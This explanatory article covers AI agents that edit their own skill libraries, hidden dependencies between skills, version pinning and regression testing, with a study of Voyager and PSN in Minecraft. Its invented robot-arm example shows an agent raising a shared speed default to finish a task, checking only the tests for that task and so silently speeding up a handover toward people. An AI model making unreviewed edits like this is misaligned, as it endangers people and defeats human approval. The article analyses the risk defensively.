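# When AI agents rewrite their own stored skills: versions, hidden dependencies and regression testing

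## Skills that call other skills, and what an edit can change

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. Its output can run a program, edit a file, operate a web browser or move a robot, and the result of each step goes back into the model before the next step. Many agents also keep procedures from earlier work. A *skill* is a reusable procedure that an agent stores and applies later, and a *skill library* is the collection of skills it can use. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) surveys 124 papers, most of them on libraries that change as the agent gains experience. The survey includes 103 papers from the first five months of 2026 and only two from 2023.

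As a skill library grows, its skills begin to call one another. Editing one skill can then change what several others do, even though their text is unchanged and a reviewer may have accepted them months earlier. Programmers have long dealt with this in ordinary software, but in a skill library the agent makes edits itself, often in the middle of a task, and many of the skills are written in prose.

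### Program code and written instructions

A skill written in code is usually a function, a named block of instructions that takes inputs and returns a result. *Voyager* (2023), a Minecraft agent, has an early library of such skills. It prompts its model to write generic functions that more complex functions can reuse. Robotics researchers took up the idea, and *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes systems that use it. One of them, LYRA, stores Python skills that a person has accepted. Another, EmbodiedEvo, has one store for code that carries out an operation and checks its effect, and a second for text lessons on when to act and what tends to go wrong.

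A written skill is a set of instructions in ordinary language. The common format is a folder containing a file named SKILL.md. Anthropic introduced this format and, in December 2025, released it as an open standard called Agent Skills. The Agent Skills *Specification* requires a short header with a name and a description of what the skill does and when to use it. The author may write anything below the header. The folder can also hold scripts, reference documents and templates, so one skill often combines prose and code.

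Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills*, sort skills by whether the main instructions come with text, executable code, or both. Code makes a step more repeatable, but someone has to version it, test it and maintain the packages it needs. The mixed form takes the most coordination because the prose has to keep matching the scripts it describes.

### How an agent finds, loads and edits a skill

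Agents load written skills in stages to save space in the model's context. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) gives the example of a skill for PDF documents. At startup, the agent puts the name and description of every installed skill in the system prompt, the text that precedes a conversation. When a request matches the PDF skill's description, Claude reads that skill's full SKILL.md file. This file mentions a second file, forms.md, which Claude opens only if the task involves filling in a form. The skill's folder also contains a Python script that extracts form fields, and Claude can run the script without reading it. An edit to the script can therefore change the outcome of a task without changing the instructions the model reads.

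A skill's name connects a request to a file. Agent Skills' *How to add skills support to your agent* advises developers to keep a table that maps each skill's name to its location on disk. If the agent rereads the file each time the skill is activated, it picks up any edits made since the last activation.

When two skills share a name, a rule decides which one runs. The same guide describes it as a universal convention that a skill in the current project overrides one in the user's home folder. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a personal skill named `deploy` instead takes precedence over a project's `deploy`, according to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*. Two agents on the same computer can therefore run different procedures under one name. Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Skills Are Not Islands*, analyzed more than 1.43 million skills and found that 58.73% share their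 name with at least one other.

A *revision* is any edit to a stored skill, or a new skill that replaces it under the same name or role. In Claude Code, a revision to SKILL.md takes effect without restarting the session. But instructions that Claude has already loaded stay in the conversation in their old wording, so a long session can contain steps from before and after an edit.

People make many of these revisions, but agents make them too. In one modest example, Claude Code's `/verify` skill builds and runs an application to confirm that a code change works. If nobody has recorded how to launch the application, Claude works out a method and writes it into a new SKILL.md, which later runs and other agents follow. Claude edits that file only after its instructions have caused a problem in a run, such as a failed command. In *Agent Skill Evolution*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reconstructed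 the histories of 3,159 revised skills from public code repositories and found the signature of an AI agent or bot on over a third of the revision commits (recorded changes to a repository).

### How one skill comes to rely on another

A *caller* is a skill that uses another skill, directly or through other skills. In code, one skill uses another through a function call, which contains the other function's name. When the program reaches the call, it runs whatever function currently has that name.

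When skills are written in prose, the link from one to another can be a single sentence. Wang and colleagues reproduce two versions of a real skill, note-organizer, which files a user's notes. The first version tells the agent to add a changelog entry with a timestamp, the type of operation and a description in Chinese. The last version tells it to follow "the changelog skill format" instead. Those details are now in a separate changelog skill that note-organizer calls, so an edit to the changelog skill can change what note-organizer writes.

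One skill can also depend on another through a file. Claude Code's `/run-skill-generator` gets an application running from a clean environment and saves the install commands, settings and launch script that worked. `/run` and `/verify` then follow this saved recipe, so both behave differently if the generator later records a different launch command. These dependencies can be harder to see than a function call. For example, one skill might export sales figures to a spreadsheet, and another might draw a chart from its contents. Neither skill has to mention the other, because they share only the file's location and layout.

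The Agent Skills format has no field for declaring any of these links. Jia and colleagues found the evidence for them scattered across headers, prose and scripts. Skill authors can add their own field, but Zhu and Wang (2026) found no `dependencies` field in the headers of the 549 public skills they examined in *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills*.

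### The newest version or a fixed one

Looking up skills by name lets a repair to one skill reach all its callers at once, but a mistake spreads the same way. Zhu and Wang illustrate the risk with a hypothetical skill called invoice-pay. A user authorizes it to make one payment using a second skill, bank-wire, at version 2.1. The reference to bank-wire is not tied to that version, so it later resolves to version 2.2, which contacts an analytics service and changes the recipient before submitting the payment. The invoice-pay folder has not changed since the user authorized it, and its digital signature is still valid.

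The alternative is *pinning*, binding a caller to one exact version of the skill it uses so that later revisions do not affect it. With bank-wire pinned at 2.1, the payment would have gone to the original recipient. However, a pinned caller also misses every repair. If version 2.1 mishandles some account numbers, invoice-pay will keep mishandling them until somebody changes the pinned version.

The large model providers support both arrangements. According to Anthropic's *Skills*, a reference page for programmers, references to "latest" resolve to a skill's newest version. Developers can instead pin a version by using its identifier, as Anthropic's *Versions* explains. OpenAI's *Versions* describes each upload as a new version that nobody can alter afterwards. OpenAI's *Skills* lists a skill's default version separately from its latest one, so a developer can upload a revision without making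 it the default. These controls determine which version of a skill an agent receives, but they don't affect a sentence inside a skill that names another skill without giving a version, as in note-organizer.

A whole library can also be pinned. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) tied its robot agents' runs to a single commit of a shared skill repository. Three early runs used another commit, which the paper says has the same skills but differs in three scripts. Many libraries lack even this much record-keeping, and Li describes them as "versioned rarely".

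### An invented example: a robot arm that moves faster

The following case is invented. A robot arm has five skills in code: `move_to`, `pick`, `place`, `pour` and `hand_over_to_person`. The first moves the gripper to a given position, and the other four call it. In outline, two of them look like this:

```python
def move_to(target, speed=0.10):   # metres per second
    ...

def hand_over_to_person(person):
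    move_to(person.hand)
    open_gripper()
```

The call inside `hand_over_to_person` gives no speed, so the arm uses the default of 0.10 m/s. An engineer watched several handovers at that speed and approved the skill.

Some weeks later, a packing task runs out of time. The agent inspects the log, finds that slow movements took up most of the time, and raises the default speed in `move_to` from 0.10 to 0.40 m/s. A 60-centimetre movement now takes 1.5 seconds instead of 6, ignoring acceleration and deceleration. The agent reruns the tests for `pick` and `place`, the skills the packing task uses. One test checks that the object is in the gripper, and the other checks that it ends up at the right spot on the table. Both pass, the packing task finishes on time, and the agent keeps the edit.

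`hand_over_to_person` now moves toward a person's hand four times as fast. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so the arm has sixteen times as much. The skill's text hasn't changed since the engineer approved it, so its content hash, a short code computed from a file's exact content, wouldn't change either.

This is a *silent change*, a change in a caller's behavior that raises no error and leaves the caller's own text untouched. Silent changes need not be harmful, and the ones to `pick` and `place` were improvements the agent wanted. A *regression* is something that worked before a revision and fails after it. If `pour` now spills water because it carries a full cup too fast, that is a regression, and an easy one to notice. The handover still gets the object to the person, so it has regressed only if a gentle approach was part of the job, and no file in the library mentions a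 gentle approach.

### Three kinds of change

Other edits to `move_to` could have affected its callers differently. One possibility is a *broken interface*. If the agent had removed the default speed and made speed a required input, every call that omits it, including the one in `hand_over_to_person`, would fail with an error message the next time it ran. This failure is a nuisance, but the error message includes the line where it occurred, and the arm doesn't move.

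Or suppose that `move_to` accepted the same inputs but stopped two centimetres above the target, to avoid scratching the table. This is a *changed result within the same interface*. No call fails, but `place` now releases its object in the air and `pour` tilts the cup from slightly higher up. A test that measures where the object lands would catch the difference, but only if someone has written it and reruns it when `move_to` changes.

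The increase in speed belongs to neither group. The arm accepts the same inputs and arrives at the same position, but it is no longer slow near people. That slowness was a *side condition* of the handover, a circumstance it relied on but nobody wrote down. There is no error, and the existing tests pass because none of them measures speed. A test for the handover would probably pass as well if it checked only that the object changed hands.

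Of the three, only the broken interface reliably raises an error, and only in code. If someone deletes the changelog skill, note-organizer will still contain the instruction to follow the changelog skill's format, and the model may make up a plausible one. Claude Code also tolerates mistakes in a skill's header. It ignores unrecognized fields without reporting an error, and if it cannot parse the header, it loads the skill with no fields set.

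If somebody writes a side condition into a skill before an edit breaks it, the violation can show up as an ordinary error. A line in `hand_over_to_person` that halts the arm when its speed near a person exceeds 0.10 m/s would have stopped the first fast handover. Some skill formats have a place for such limits. In *OpenGo* (2026), which describes a robotic dog, each skill has separate fields for parameters and constraints, and new skills go through code review and simulation before they enter the library. But somebody has to think of the limit first, and there was little reason to think of this one while `move_to` was slow.

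After each revision, anyone who wants to keep such a library audited needs to find every caller the revision affects and check, through tests or a renewed review, that those callers are still acceptable. In the robot library, a text search for `move_to` quickly finds all four callers. Knowing what to check in `hand_over_to_person` is harder, because the engineer who approved it never had to consider what speed would be too fast.

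## How ordinary software protects the users of a changed component

Programmers had to manage shared, changing components long before agents kept skill libraries. They publish reusable code as *packages*, also called libraries, in public registries such as npm for JavaScript, Maven Central for Java and crates.io for Rust, where packages are called crates. If package A uses package B, A is a *dependent* of B, and B is a *dependency* of A. Dependencies usually have dependencies of their own, so a program also relies on *transitive* dependencies, which its author never chose. Any of these packages can change in a new release, and its maintainer rarely knows everyone who uses it.

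### Version numbers as a promise

The most common convention for warning dependents is Semantic Versioning, a specification originally written by Tom Preston-Werner, a cofounder of GitHub. A version number has three parts, as in 3.1.0. The maintainer raises the first part, the major version, for a change incompatible with earlier releases. They raise the second, the minor version, for a new feature that leaves existing uses intact, and the third, the patch version, for a compatible bug fix.

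The maintainer also has to declare a *public API*, the functions and behavior that other software may rely on, because without one nobody can say what counts as compatible. Nobody may alter a version after its release, so even a correction gets a new version number.

The specification gives the example of a package called Firetruck, which needs a feature introduced in version 3.1.0 of another package, Ladder. Firetruck's author declares that Firetruck accepts any version of Ladder from 3.1.0 up to but not including 4.0.0. When Ladder 3.2.0 comes out, a package manager (the program that downloads and installs dependencies) can install it without any action from Firetruck's author. Firetruck misses fixes if the range is too narrow, and will sooner or later receive an incompatible Ladder if it is too wide.

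This works only if maintainers number their releases correctly. *Breaking Bad?* (Ochoa, Degueule and colleagues, 2021) examined 119,879 upgrades of Java libraries in Maven Central and found breaking changes in 20.1% of the minor and patch releases, which are supposed to contain none. That share fell from 67.7% in 2005 to 16.0% in 2018. Most breaking changes were in code that no dependent used, and breaking changes affected only 7.9% of the 293,817 dependents in the study.

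Rust's figures are lower. *Semver violations are common, better tooling is the answer* reports that an automated checker, cargo-semver-checks, scanned 14,389 minor and patch releases of the 1,000 most downloaded crates and found violations in 464 of them, or 3.22%. According to *Accelerating package expansion in Rust through development of a semantic versioning tool* (2023), those violations came from 173 crates, so more than one in six of these popular crates had at least one violation. Cargo, Rust's package manager, relies on every crate following the rules. The Rust Project's *Continue resolving cargo-semver-checks blockers for merging into cargo* treats 3% as a lower bound and plans further work toward building the checker into Cargo.

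Ochoa and colleagues counted only interface changes, such as a removed function, that stop compiled code from linking to the new version. Changes in behavior are harder to count. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 97 studies, concluded that existing tools detect interface breaks accurately but cover behavioral ones poorly.

One of their examples comes from scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. Version 0.22 changed the default value of a setting called gamma in one of its classifiers. Client code that never set gamma went from an accuracy of 0.05 to 0.82 without an error or a failed test. Like the faster robot arm, the code had relied on a default that somebody else changed. This change helped, but a harmful one could have gone just as unnoticed. The change also complied with Semantic Versioning, which allows breaking changes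 while the major version is 0.

### Lockfiles

With a version range, the package manager chooses a version at installation, so two people who install Firetruck a month apart may get different versions of Ladder. A *lockfile* prevents this by pinning every dependency, including the transitive ones. When the package manager first chooses versions, it records the exact versions in the lockfile, usually with a content hash of each download. Later installations use those versions until somebody updates the file.

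Hejderup and Gousios (2022), in *Can we trust tests to automate dependency updates?*, write that locking is the most stable strategy but leaves developers with outdated packages and makes them find security fixes themselves. They cite an earlier study in which 81.5% of 4,600 Java projects kept outdated dependencies.

Many projects therefore combine a lockfile with a service such as GitHub's Dependabot. When a dependency has a new release, Dependabot proposes the update as a *pull request*, a change that maintainers can accept or reject. The lockfile gives them time to decide, but they still need to know whether the new version is acceptable. The project's tests run against it, and maintainers often take a pass as evidence that they can merge the update.

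### Testing every dependent

A maintainer can also look for trouble before releasing a change. Each package lists its dependencies, and reading all those lists backwards gives a *reverse dependency graph*, which shows the dependents of any given package. *Cargo Crusader*, a tool for Rust maintainers, uses it in a direct way:

1. It asks crates.io for every published crate that depends on the maintainer's crate.
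2. It downloads each of them and builds it against the current release.
3. It builds each one again against the unreleased version.
4. It reports any differences.

The tool's documentation warns that this means running untrusted code from the internet, and strongly recommends a sandbox.

Rust's compiler developers apply the same idea to almost all public Rust code, since every crate depends on the compiler. Their tool, *Crater*, collects projects from crates.io and GitHub, builds and tests them with two versions of the compiler, and compares the results. A crate that passes with the old compiler and fails with the new one counts as a regression. If it fails with both, that isn't evidence against the new compiler. Crater builds and tests without updating dependencies or using the network, so neither can cause a difference between the two runs.

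The compiler developers don't need to understand these crates, because the crates' authors have already written tests for what matters to them, but they need a uniform way to run those tests. In *My randline project is tested by Crater*, the programmer alexwlchan describes receiving a warning that a future version of Cargo would break a small project. According to the post, Crater can exist because most Rust projects use `cargo build` and `cargo test`, whereas Python projects use too many different methods for a similar tool to work.

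A Crater run that only checks whether code compiles takes three to four days, according to *Crater*, a chapter in the Rust Project's guide for compiler developers. Runs that build the crates, with or without their tests, take five to six days on average. Because runs are slow, developers request one only when a change is large or might break something, and a triage team adds it to a queue.

Even a run of that size misses a lot. Crater can't test companies' private code, and it runs only on Linux with one family of processors. It also leaves out many public crates, including some that no longer compile, need network access or have *flaky* tests, which pass and fail at random. The Rust Project warns developers that a successful run doesn't guarantee that nothing will break.

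### Rerunning only the affected tests

Few maintainers can spend six days checking an edit. Even within a single program, it can take too long to rerun the whole *regression suite*, the stored tests that programmers use to look for regressions after a change. *Regression test selection* reduces the work by running only the tests whose results the change could affect.

*A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique* (Rothermel and Harrold, 1997) gives an algorithm for choosing which tests to rerun after a change. Before the change, a programmer runs each test and records its path through the program. After the change, the algorithm compares the old and new programs along matching branches until it reaches a statement whose text differs. It then selects every test whose recorded path reached that point.

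They illustrate it with a procedure that averages the numbers in a file and returns an error if it finds a negative one. The suite has three tests: an empty file, a file containing −1, and a file containing 1, 2 and 3. A programmer then adds a statement to the error branch and accidentally deletes one from the code that handles non-negative numbers. The algorithm selects the test with −1, which reached the error branch, and the test with 1, 2 and 3, which reached the deleted statement. It skips the empty-file test, which reached neither.

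Rothermel and Harrold call a selection method *safe* if it chooses every test in the existing suite that can reveal a fault in the modified program. Their proof relies on the fact that, in an ordinary program, a test that executes the same statements before and after an edit produces the same output if nothing else has changed. If that test passed before, it must pass again, so skipping it loses nothing. The method may select some tests unnecessarily, and it can't make up for missing tests.

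### Where a language-model agent breaks the guarantee

The proof assumes *controlled regression testing*, Rothermel and Harrold's term for running the new program under the same conditions as the old one, with only the code changed. Those conditions are difficult to maintain for an agent because a language model can produce different outputs from the same input, and the agent's surroundings can change. A website may have a new layout, a provider may have replaced the model, or somebody may have moved the cup a robot is supposed to pick up. A test can then fail without ever using the edited skill, or use it and pass by luck.

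Ordinary software doesn't meet this condition perfectly either. Maksymiuk (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Build and Test Outcomes of Dependency Updates*, installed, built and tested 2,777 proposed updates to JavaScript projects, normally three times each. The outcomes differed between runs for 4.0% of the updates, so most results are still usable. The differences arose mostly in the tests and were more common in projects whose tests involved a web browser.

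Agents' results normally vary between runs, and researchers plan for this. *Who Broke Me?* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared ways for language-model agents to repair broken software in three rounds because individual results varied. Suppose a test of an agent's skill passes nine times out of ten with no edit. If failures are independent, a suite of 20 such tests passes completely in only about 12% of runs (0.9 to the power of 20), so a rule that requires every test to pass would reject most harmless edits. Yet an edit that lowers one test's success rate from 90% to 60% would still pass a single run of that test 60% of the time.

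This also weakens the assumption that the old program finished and gave the specified output on every test. One recorded pass is enough to show this for an ordinary program under fixed conditions, but an agent that passed a test once might fail it on another run.

The algorithm also needs to know which parts of the program a test used. A program can record that for code, but when a model reads a written skill, a log can show only which files it opened, not which sentences influenced its actions. Rewriting one skill's description could affect every test, because the system prompt contains every installed skill's description. The edit changes the model's input on every task and could lead it to choose a different skill. A safe selection would then have to include the whole suite, just as Rothermel and Harrold's algorithm selects every test when a programmer inserts a new check at the start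 of a procedure.

Finally, the suite must contain no *obsolete* tests, which demand results the new specification no longer allows. Identifying them requires knowing what the new version is supposed to do. If an agent rewrites a skill mid-task and an old test fails, the skill may be faulty or its purpose may have changed, and often there is no separate specification to show which.

### How much the dependents' tests detect

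Rerunning tests helps only if they can detect the change. To measure this, Hejderup and Gousios identified the calls that 521 Java projects made to their dependencies and recorded which of them the projects' own tests exercised. In the median project, tests covered 58% of calls to direct dependencies and 21% of calls to transitive dependencies.

They then planted 1,122,420 small faults in dependencies of 262 projects. A typical fault changed an arithmetic operator or replaced one comparison with another. On average, the projects' tests detected 47% of the faults in direct dependencies and 35% of those in transitive ones. These figures overstate how many faults the tests would catch in general, because the researchers planted faults only in functions that the tests already executed. If faults were spread evenly across all the functions a project uses, its tests would probably detect about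 a quarter of those in direct dependencies.

As an alternative, Hejderup and Gousios built Uppdatera, a tool that compares the old and new versions of a dependency and, without running the program, follows the possible chains of calls from the changed functions back to the project. It detected 74% of the planted faults in direct dependencies and 64% in transitive ones. They also tried it on 22 real updates that Dependabot had proposed, four of which they judged unsafe after reading the code. Uppdatera flagged all four, while the projects' tests missed three. However, it also flagged seven of the 15 safe updates, partly because it can't always distinguish a reorganization of code from a change in what the code does. The sample is small, and a project maintainer had confirmed the researchers' judgment on only one of the unsafe updates.

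A later experiment found a much higher detection rate, but with cruder faults. In *Client–Library Compatibility Testing with API Interaction Snapshots*, Monce, Degueule and colleagues (2025) used 27 dependents of two popular Java libraries. They chose 158 library functions that the dependents' tests reached and, one function at a time, replaced the code inside with a single empty or zero return value. The tests detected 89% of these faults. Together with the earlier result, this suggests that tests usually detect when a function stops working but often miss slight changes in its behaviour.

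Monce and colleagues give a real example of the subtler kind. The Java library commons-text has a function that splits text into a list. Up to version 1.9, it returned a new list that the caller could extend. Version 1.10, a minor release, returned a list of fixed size. A test that splits "apple,banana" and checks for two fruits passes with both versions, but code that adds a third fruit to the list fails with 1.10.

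Their own method records a *snapshot* of each call to the library while the tests run, including the inputs and the returned value, then compares the snapshots from the old and new versions. It detected 96% of the planted faults, including ten that the tests had missed. The seven it missed affected reading or writing outside the program, which did not show up in the recorded values. The method would also miss the robot arm's faster handover, because the call to `move_to` and its returned value stay the same and only the motion changes.

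Language models can write some of the missing tests. In *BreakGuard*, Raj, Baudry and Costa (2026) collected 89 real updates that had broken Java projects. They gave three models the code that called the updated library, but not the projects' existing tests, and asked for new tests. A generated test counted as detecting a break if it passed with the old library and failed with the new one. The best setup detected 27 of the 89 breaks (30.3%), at a mean cost of about $0.90 per detected break. Most of the detected breaks were crashes, and the tests missed most changes in behavior. The three models (GPT-4o, Qwen3-Coder and GPT-OSS) date from 2024 and 2025, so the result probably understates what current models can do.

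When a test does fail, somebody still has to find the cause. In *Who Broke Me?*, Chen and colleagues describe a chatbot plugin that upgraded lodash, a JavaScript library, from version 3.10.1 to 4.17.21. The plugin called lodash's `sample` function to get three random items. The new version ignored the requested number and returned one item, and six tests failed. None of the error messages mentioned lodash. The change from version 3 to 4 correctly signalled incompatible changes, but it didn't show which of them affected the plugin.

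Across 100 such cases in Python and JavaScript, failing tests used a median of five library functions, three of which had changed. The researchers' tool runs the failing test with both library versions, looks for calls that return different values, and gives a repair agent the relevant code changes. This raised the average repair success rate by up to 17% over an agent without that evidence.

### What a skill library must supply first

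Some of these protections carry over easily to skills. A skill library can give every revision its own number and leave it unaltered afterwards, as some model providers already do for uploaded skills. It could also keep a lockfile that pins a skill together with everything the skill uses. Major, minor and patch numbers are harder to adopt because they require a declared public API, and a written skill doesn't separate the instructions that callers rely on from incidental wording. The agent would also have to judge whether its own edit was compatible, and Chen and colleagues' review cites evidence that even self-described expert programmers can't do this reliably for Java.

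Lockfiles and reverse dependency graphs also need declared dependencies, which the Agent Skills format has no field for. The declarations have to cover indirect dependencies too, because a study of npm cited in Chen and colleagues' review found that 57.8% of the breaking changes that reached dependents came from them. Declarations can also be wrong. Three of the 22 real updates that Hejderup and Gousios examined were for packages that the project declared but didn't use, and the review reports that most dependents call indirect dependencies without declaring them. A skill library would have to compare its declarations with the skills and files that its agents use.

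The library also needs *tests owned by callers*. The tests for a shared skill reflect what its author expected it to do, but each caller may rely on something else. The robot's handover needs its own test of speed near a person, and the library has to rerun that test whenever `move_to` changes. A standard command for testing any skill, like the one Rust has for crates, would help. A library of a few dozen skills could then retest every caller after each edit without having to choose which ones to test, although each test might require several model calls or time on a physical robot.

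*Repeatable results* take the most work. The tester can use the same model version throughout, restore the same files before each run, and compare success rates over many runs. Web pages and physical surroundings need recorded copies or a simulator, which may differ from the originals in important ways. Crater avoids part of this difficulty by leaving out crates that need the network. Doing the same in a skill library would leave skills that send payments or read live websites untested.

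## Two Minecraft agents that store and repair their own programs

Minecraft is a video game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools. Better tools need harder materials, so a player works up from a wooden pickaxe through stone and iron to diamond. The game suits experiments on skill libraries because researchers can restart the world, rerun a stored program and check whether the right item is in the inventory. The skills are code, so the calls between them are explicit. Two agents, Voyager and the Programmatic Skill Network, have built libraries in Minecraft, but only the Programmatic Skill Network repairs skills after storing them.

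### Voyager saves what worked once

Voyager dates from 2023 and ran on GPT-4, so its results are now mainly of historical interest. *Voyager* describes a loop in which the model proposes a task that suits the agent's inventory and surroundings, then writes a JavaScript function to carry it out. The system runs the function in the game and adds error messages and game feedback, such as a note that the agent needs two more planks, to the next prompt so the model can revise its code. A second instance of GPT-4 judges whether the agent has completed the task. If so, Voyager stores the function as a skill. If the agent is still stuck after four rounds, it moves on to another task.

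A cheaper model writes a description of each stored function, and Voyager converts the description into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that lets a program compare texts by meaning. For a new task, Voyager finds the five skills whose descriptions best match its plan and puts their code in the prompt, where the model can build on them.

The library helped, though the experiments were small. With the library, Voyager made a diamond tool in one of three runs, after 102 rounds of prompting. It made none in three runs without the library. In a new world with an empty inventory, it completed four unfamiliar tasks in every attempt, averaging 18 to 21 rounds. Without the library, it needed 26 to 36 rounds and failed once.

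Voyager has no step for repairing a stored skill, but it can replace one by accident if the model gives a new function a name already in use. A June 2026 review of the agent's published code, also titled *Voyager*, found that the new function then overwrites the live skill and its entry in the search index. Older copies remain on disk in versioned files. When a program runs, Voyager gives the game every stored function, not only the five in the prompt, so an older skill that calls the replaced function by name would get the new code. The new function only has to succeed at the task the model wrote it for. According to the review, Voyager doesn't store a test case or any preconditions with a skill, so it has no saved tests to rerun for the older skills that call the replaced function.

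### A network of skills with conditions

*Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks* (Shi, Yuan and Liu, 2026) describes an agent that deliberately revises its skill library. The agent, Programmatic Skill Network (PSN), also writes JavaScript skills for Minecraft. Each skill has *preconditions*, which must hold before it runs, and *postconditions*, which should hold afterwards. For example, a skill for making a furnace might have a nearby crafting table as a precondition and a furnace in the inventory as a postcondition. PSN adjusts these conditions as it observes more successes and failures.

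PSN also records which skills each skill calls, forming a *dependency graph*. In runs with GPT-5-mini, the graph grew to about 40 skills, with chains of calls up to six levels deep.

PSN plans a task by working backwards from the goal. If it needs an iron pickaxe, it looks for a skill whose postconditions include one, then for skills that supply any missing preconditions, and so on. If several skills would work, it favors those with a better record. If none fits, a language model writes a plan, and PSN turns it into a new skill.

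### Passing blame down and applying repairs upward

While a task runs, PSN keeps a *trace*, a list of every skill that ran, the state of the game before and after it, and whether it succeeded. If the task fails, PSN uses the trace to decide what to repair:

1. It gives a language model the code of the skill at the top of the chain, along with feedback about the failure.
2. The model proposes a change to that skill and writes separate feedback for each skill it called.
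3. PSN repeats this for the called skills, and for the skills they called, until there is no more feedback to pass down. It has not yet changed any code.
4. It then applies the proposed changes from the bottom up. After editing a skill, it writes a report of the change, which the model receives when it edits that skill's callers.

The last step lets a caller adapt to changes in the skills it calls. In one example from the paper, a skill called `ensureRawIronAndFuel` used `ensureFuel` to get fuel, then smelted iron without checking that it had enough. PSN edited both skills. The caller now counts its coal and charcoal and calls `ensureFuel` again if it has too little. `ensureFuel` used to accept coal, charcoal, oak logs or birch logs, and it returned as soon as it had any of them. The new version looks only for coal and charcoal unless the caller names another fuel, and raises an error if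 it can't find the required amount.

That is a sensible repair for smelting iron. But suppose the library also had a skill for cooking food that called `ensureFuel`, and the agent ran it in a forest with no coal. The skill used to burn logs, but now it would stop with an error. PSN would not adapt this skill, even though the dependency graph links it to `ensureFuel`, because PSN edits only skills in the trace of the failed task.

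PSN's repair prompt also instructs the model to keep each function's name and inputs unchanged. This guards against a broken interface, but the model can still change what a function returns or how it works.

A single failure often leads PSN to repair several skills. With GPT-5-mini, Shi and colleagues counted 204 failures that led to repairs. PSN repaired more than one skill after 116 of them (57%), with an average of 2.7 skills in those cases. With a weaker model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, the share was 81% of 78 failures, and the average was 5.0 skills.

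The researchers also classified 1,059 repair records by type of error. Half involved a resource miscalculation, such as forgetting that the sticks in a wooden pickaxe also use up planks. About 17% were mismatches between skills, for example when one skill returned something its caller didn't expect. An earlier edit to a called skill can cause such a mismatch, but the classification doesn't show how many arose that way.

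### How often PSN edits a skill that works

The model's diagnosis can be wrong. On the project page for *Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks*, Shi, Yuan and Liu describe a case where the agent tried to mine obsidian with an iron pickaxe. Obsidian requires a diamond pickaxe, but Qwen3 concluded that the obsidian had fallen into lava. They warn that a repair based on a mistaken diagnosis can break a working skill.

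PSN therefore edits reliable skills less often. Each skill has a score V, its estimated success rate minus an uncertainty term that shrinks as the skill runs more often. When PSN has a proposed repair for a skill, it applies the repair with probability

P = (1 − ε) · σ(γ(0.6 − V)) + ε

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The setting γ = 5 controls how sharply P falls as V rises past 0.6, and ε = 0.1 keeps P from reaching zero. For a skill with V = 1, the curve gives σ(−2) ≈ 0.12, so P ≈ 0.9 × 0.12 + 0.1 ≈ 0.21.

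| Score V | Chance that PSN applies a proposed repair |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 0.89 |
| 0.0 | 0.96 |

Since V cannot exceed 1, even a skill that has never failed has about a one-in-five chance of being edited each time the model blames it. If the chances are independent, the probability that it is edited at least once in ten such cases is 1 − 0.79^10, or about 90%.

A skill with many callers is likely to reach ten opportunities sooner, because it appears in the traces of more tasks. But the formula doesn't include the number of callers, so if two skills have equal scores, one that nine others rely on has the same chance of an edit as one that no other skill uses.

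The scores also seem to have stayed low in practice. In an appendix, Shi and colleagues track the library's average V, counting negative values as zero, in two runs with GPT-5-mini. The average stayed near zero throughout because new skills start at zero and must succeed many times to build up a score. At V = 0, PSN applies 96% of proposed repairs, so most of the library had almost no protection, though a few heavily used skills may have scored much higher without moving the average.

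Even so, the rule appears to help. Without it, PSN responded to later failures by modifying skills that already worked, and its overall success rate dipped as harder tasks arrived. With the rule, the success rate was higher and rose more steadily. This is direct evidence that unrestricted repairs cause regressions, but the paper presents the comparison only as two curves and doesn't report the number of runs. The improvement is also hard to reconcile with an average score near zero, unless most of it comes from protecting those few heavily used skills.

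### Many calls to a few skills

The project page lists the ten skills with the most direct callers in a PSN library. `setupCraftingTable` has nine, `ensureResource` has eight, the next three have five each, and the last has three. An edit to either of the top two could therefore affect a large part of a library of a few dozen skills, and more through indirect callers.

The amount of sharing depends on the model. With GPT-5-mini, about 40% of skills ended up with more than one direct caller. Across six runs with Qwen3, the average was about 9%.

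Shi and colleagues also compared these six runs with six Voyager runs that used the same model and tasks. In PSN's libraries, about seven skills per run were called by at least one other skill, while no skill in Voyager's libraries was. They attribute the lack of calls to Voyager's design, but the original *Voyager* paper describes complex skills that combine simpler ones. In a library without internal calls, rewriting one skill can't silently change another, but shared steps have to be written again in each skill.

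### The check on restructuring

PSN also reorganizes its library after successful tasks, which creates more shared skills. In one case, it had separate skills for mining oak logs and birch logs. It wrote a general `mineLogs` skill that takes the wood type as an input, and reduced the two older skills to short calls to it. A mistake in `mineLogs` now affects both oak and birch mining.

PSN allows five patterns of restructuring, all of which are supposed to leave behavior unchanged. Of 139 proposals in the experiments, 60 replaced code inside a skill with a call to an existing skill, and 48 moved steps shared by several skills into a new skill. The remaining 31 merged or generalized similar skills.

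Before changing any code, PSN checks each proposal's syntax and data types and whether it preserves the skill's meaning. These checks rejected 43 proposals, and PSN provisionally applied the other 96. After applying a change, PSN looks at the success rate over a window of three recent tasks that involved the affected skills. If the rate falls by more than 20%, PSN uses a log to reverse the change.

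With only three tasks, the success rate can be 0, 33, 67 or 100%. Losing even one success exceeds the 20% limit, so the rule amounts to reversing any change after which fewer tasks succeed. That is strict enough to reject some harmless changes. If each task normally succeeds 90% of the time and all three succeeded before the change, there is a 27% chance that at least one fails afterwards by bad luck.

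The weakness of this check is that three tasks may leave some callers untested. `setupCraftingTable` has nine direct callers. If each task uses a different one, the check covers three of them and has a two-in-three chance of missing a fault that affects only one of the nine, assuming each is equally likely to be affected. A long task might run several callers and improve the coverage. But recent tasks may resemble one another because the agent moves on to harder goals over time, and they may not use skills it learned early. According to the project page, some skills with many callers rarely run.

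The check can also miss a caller that has become less reliable, since the caller may still succeed on a single run. It tests only whether the agent reached its goal, so a skill that now uses twice as much wood, or takes the agent through a more dangerous area, would still pass if it produced the right item.

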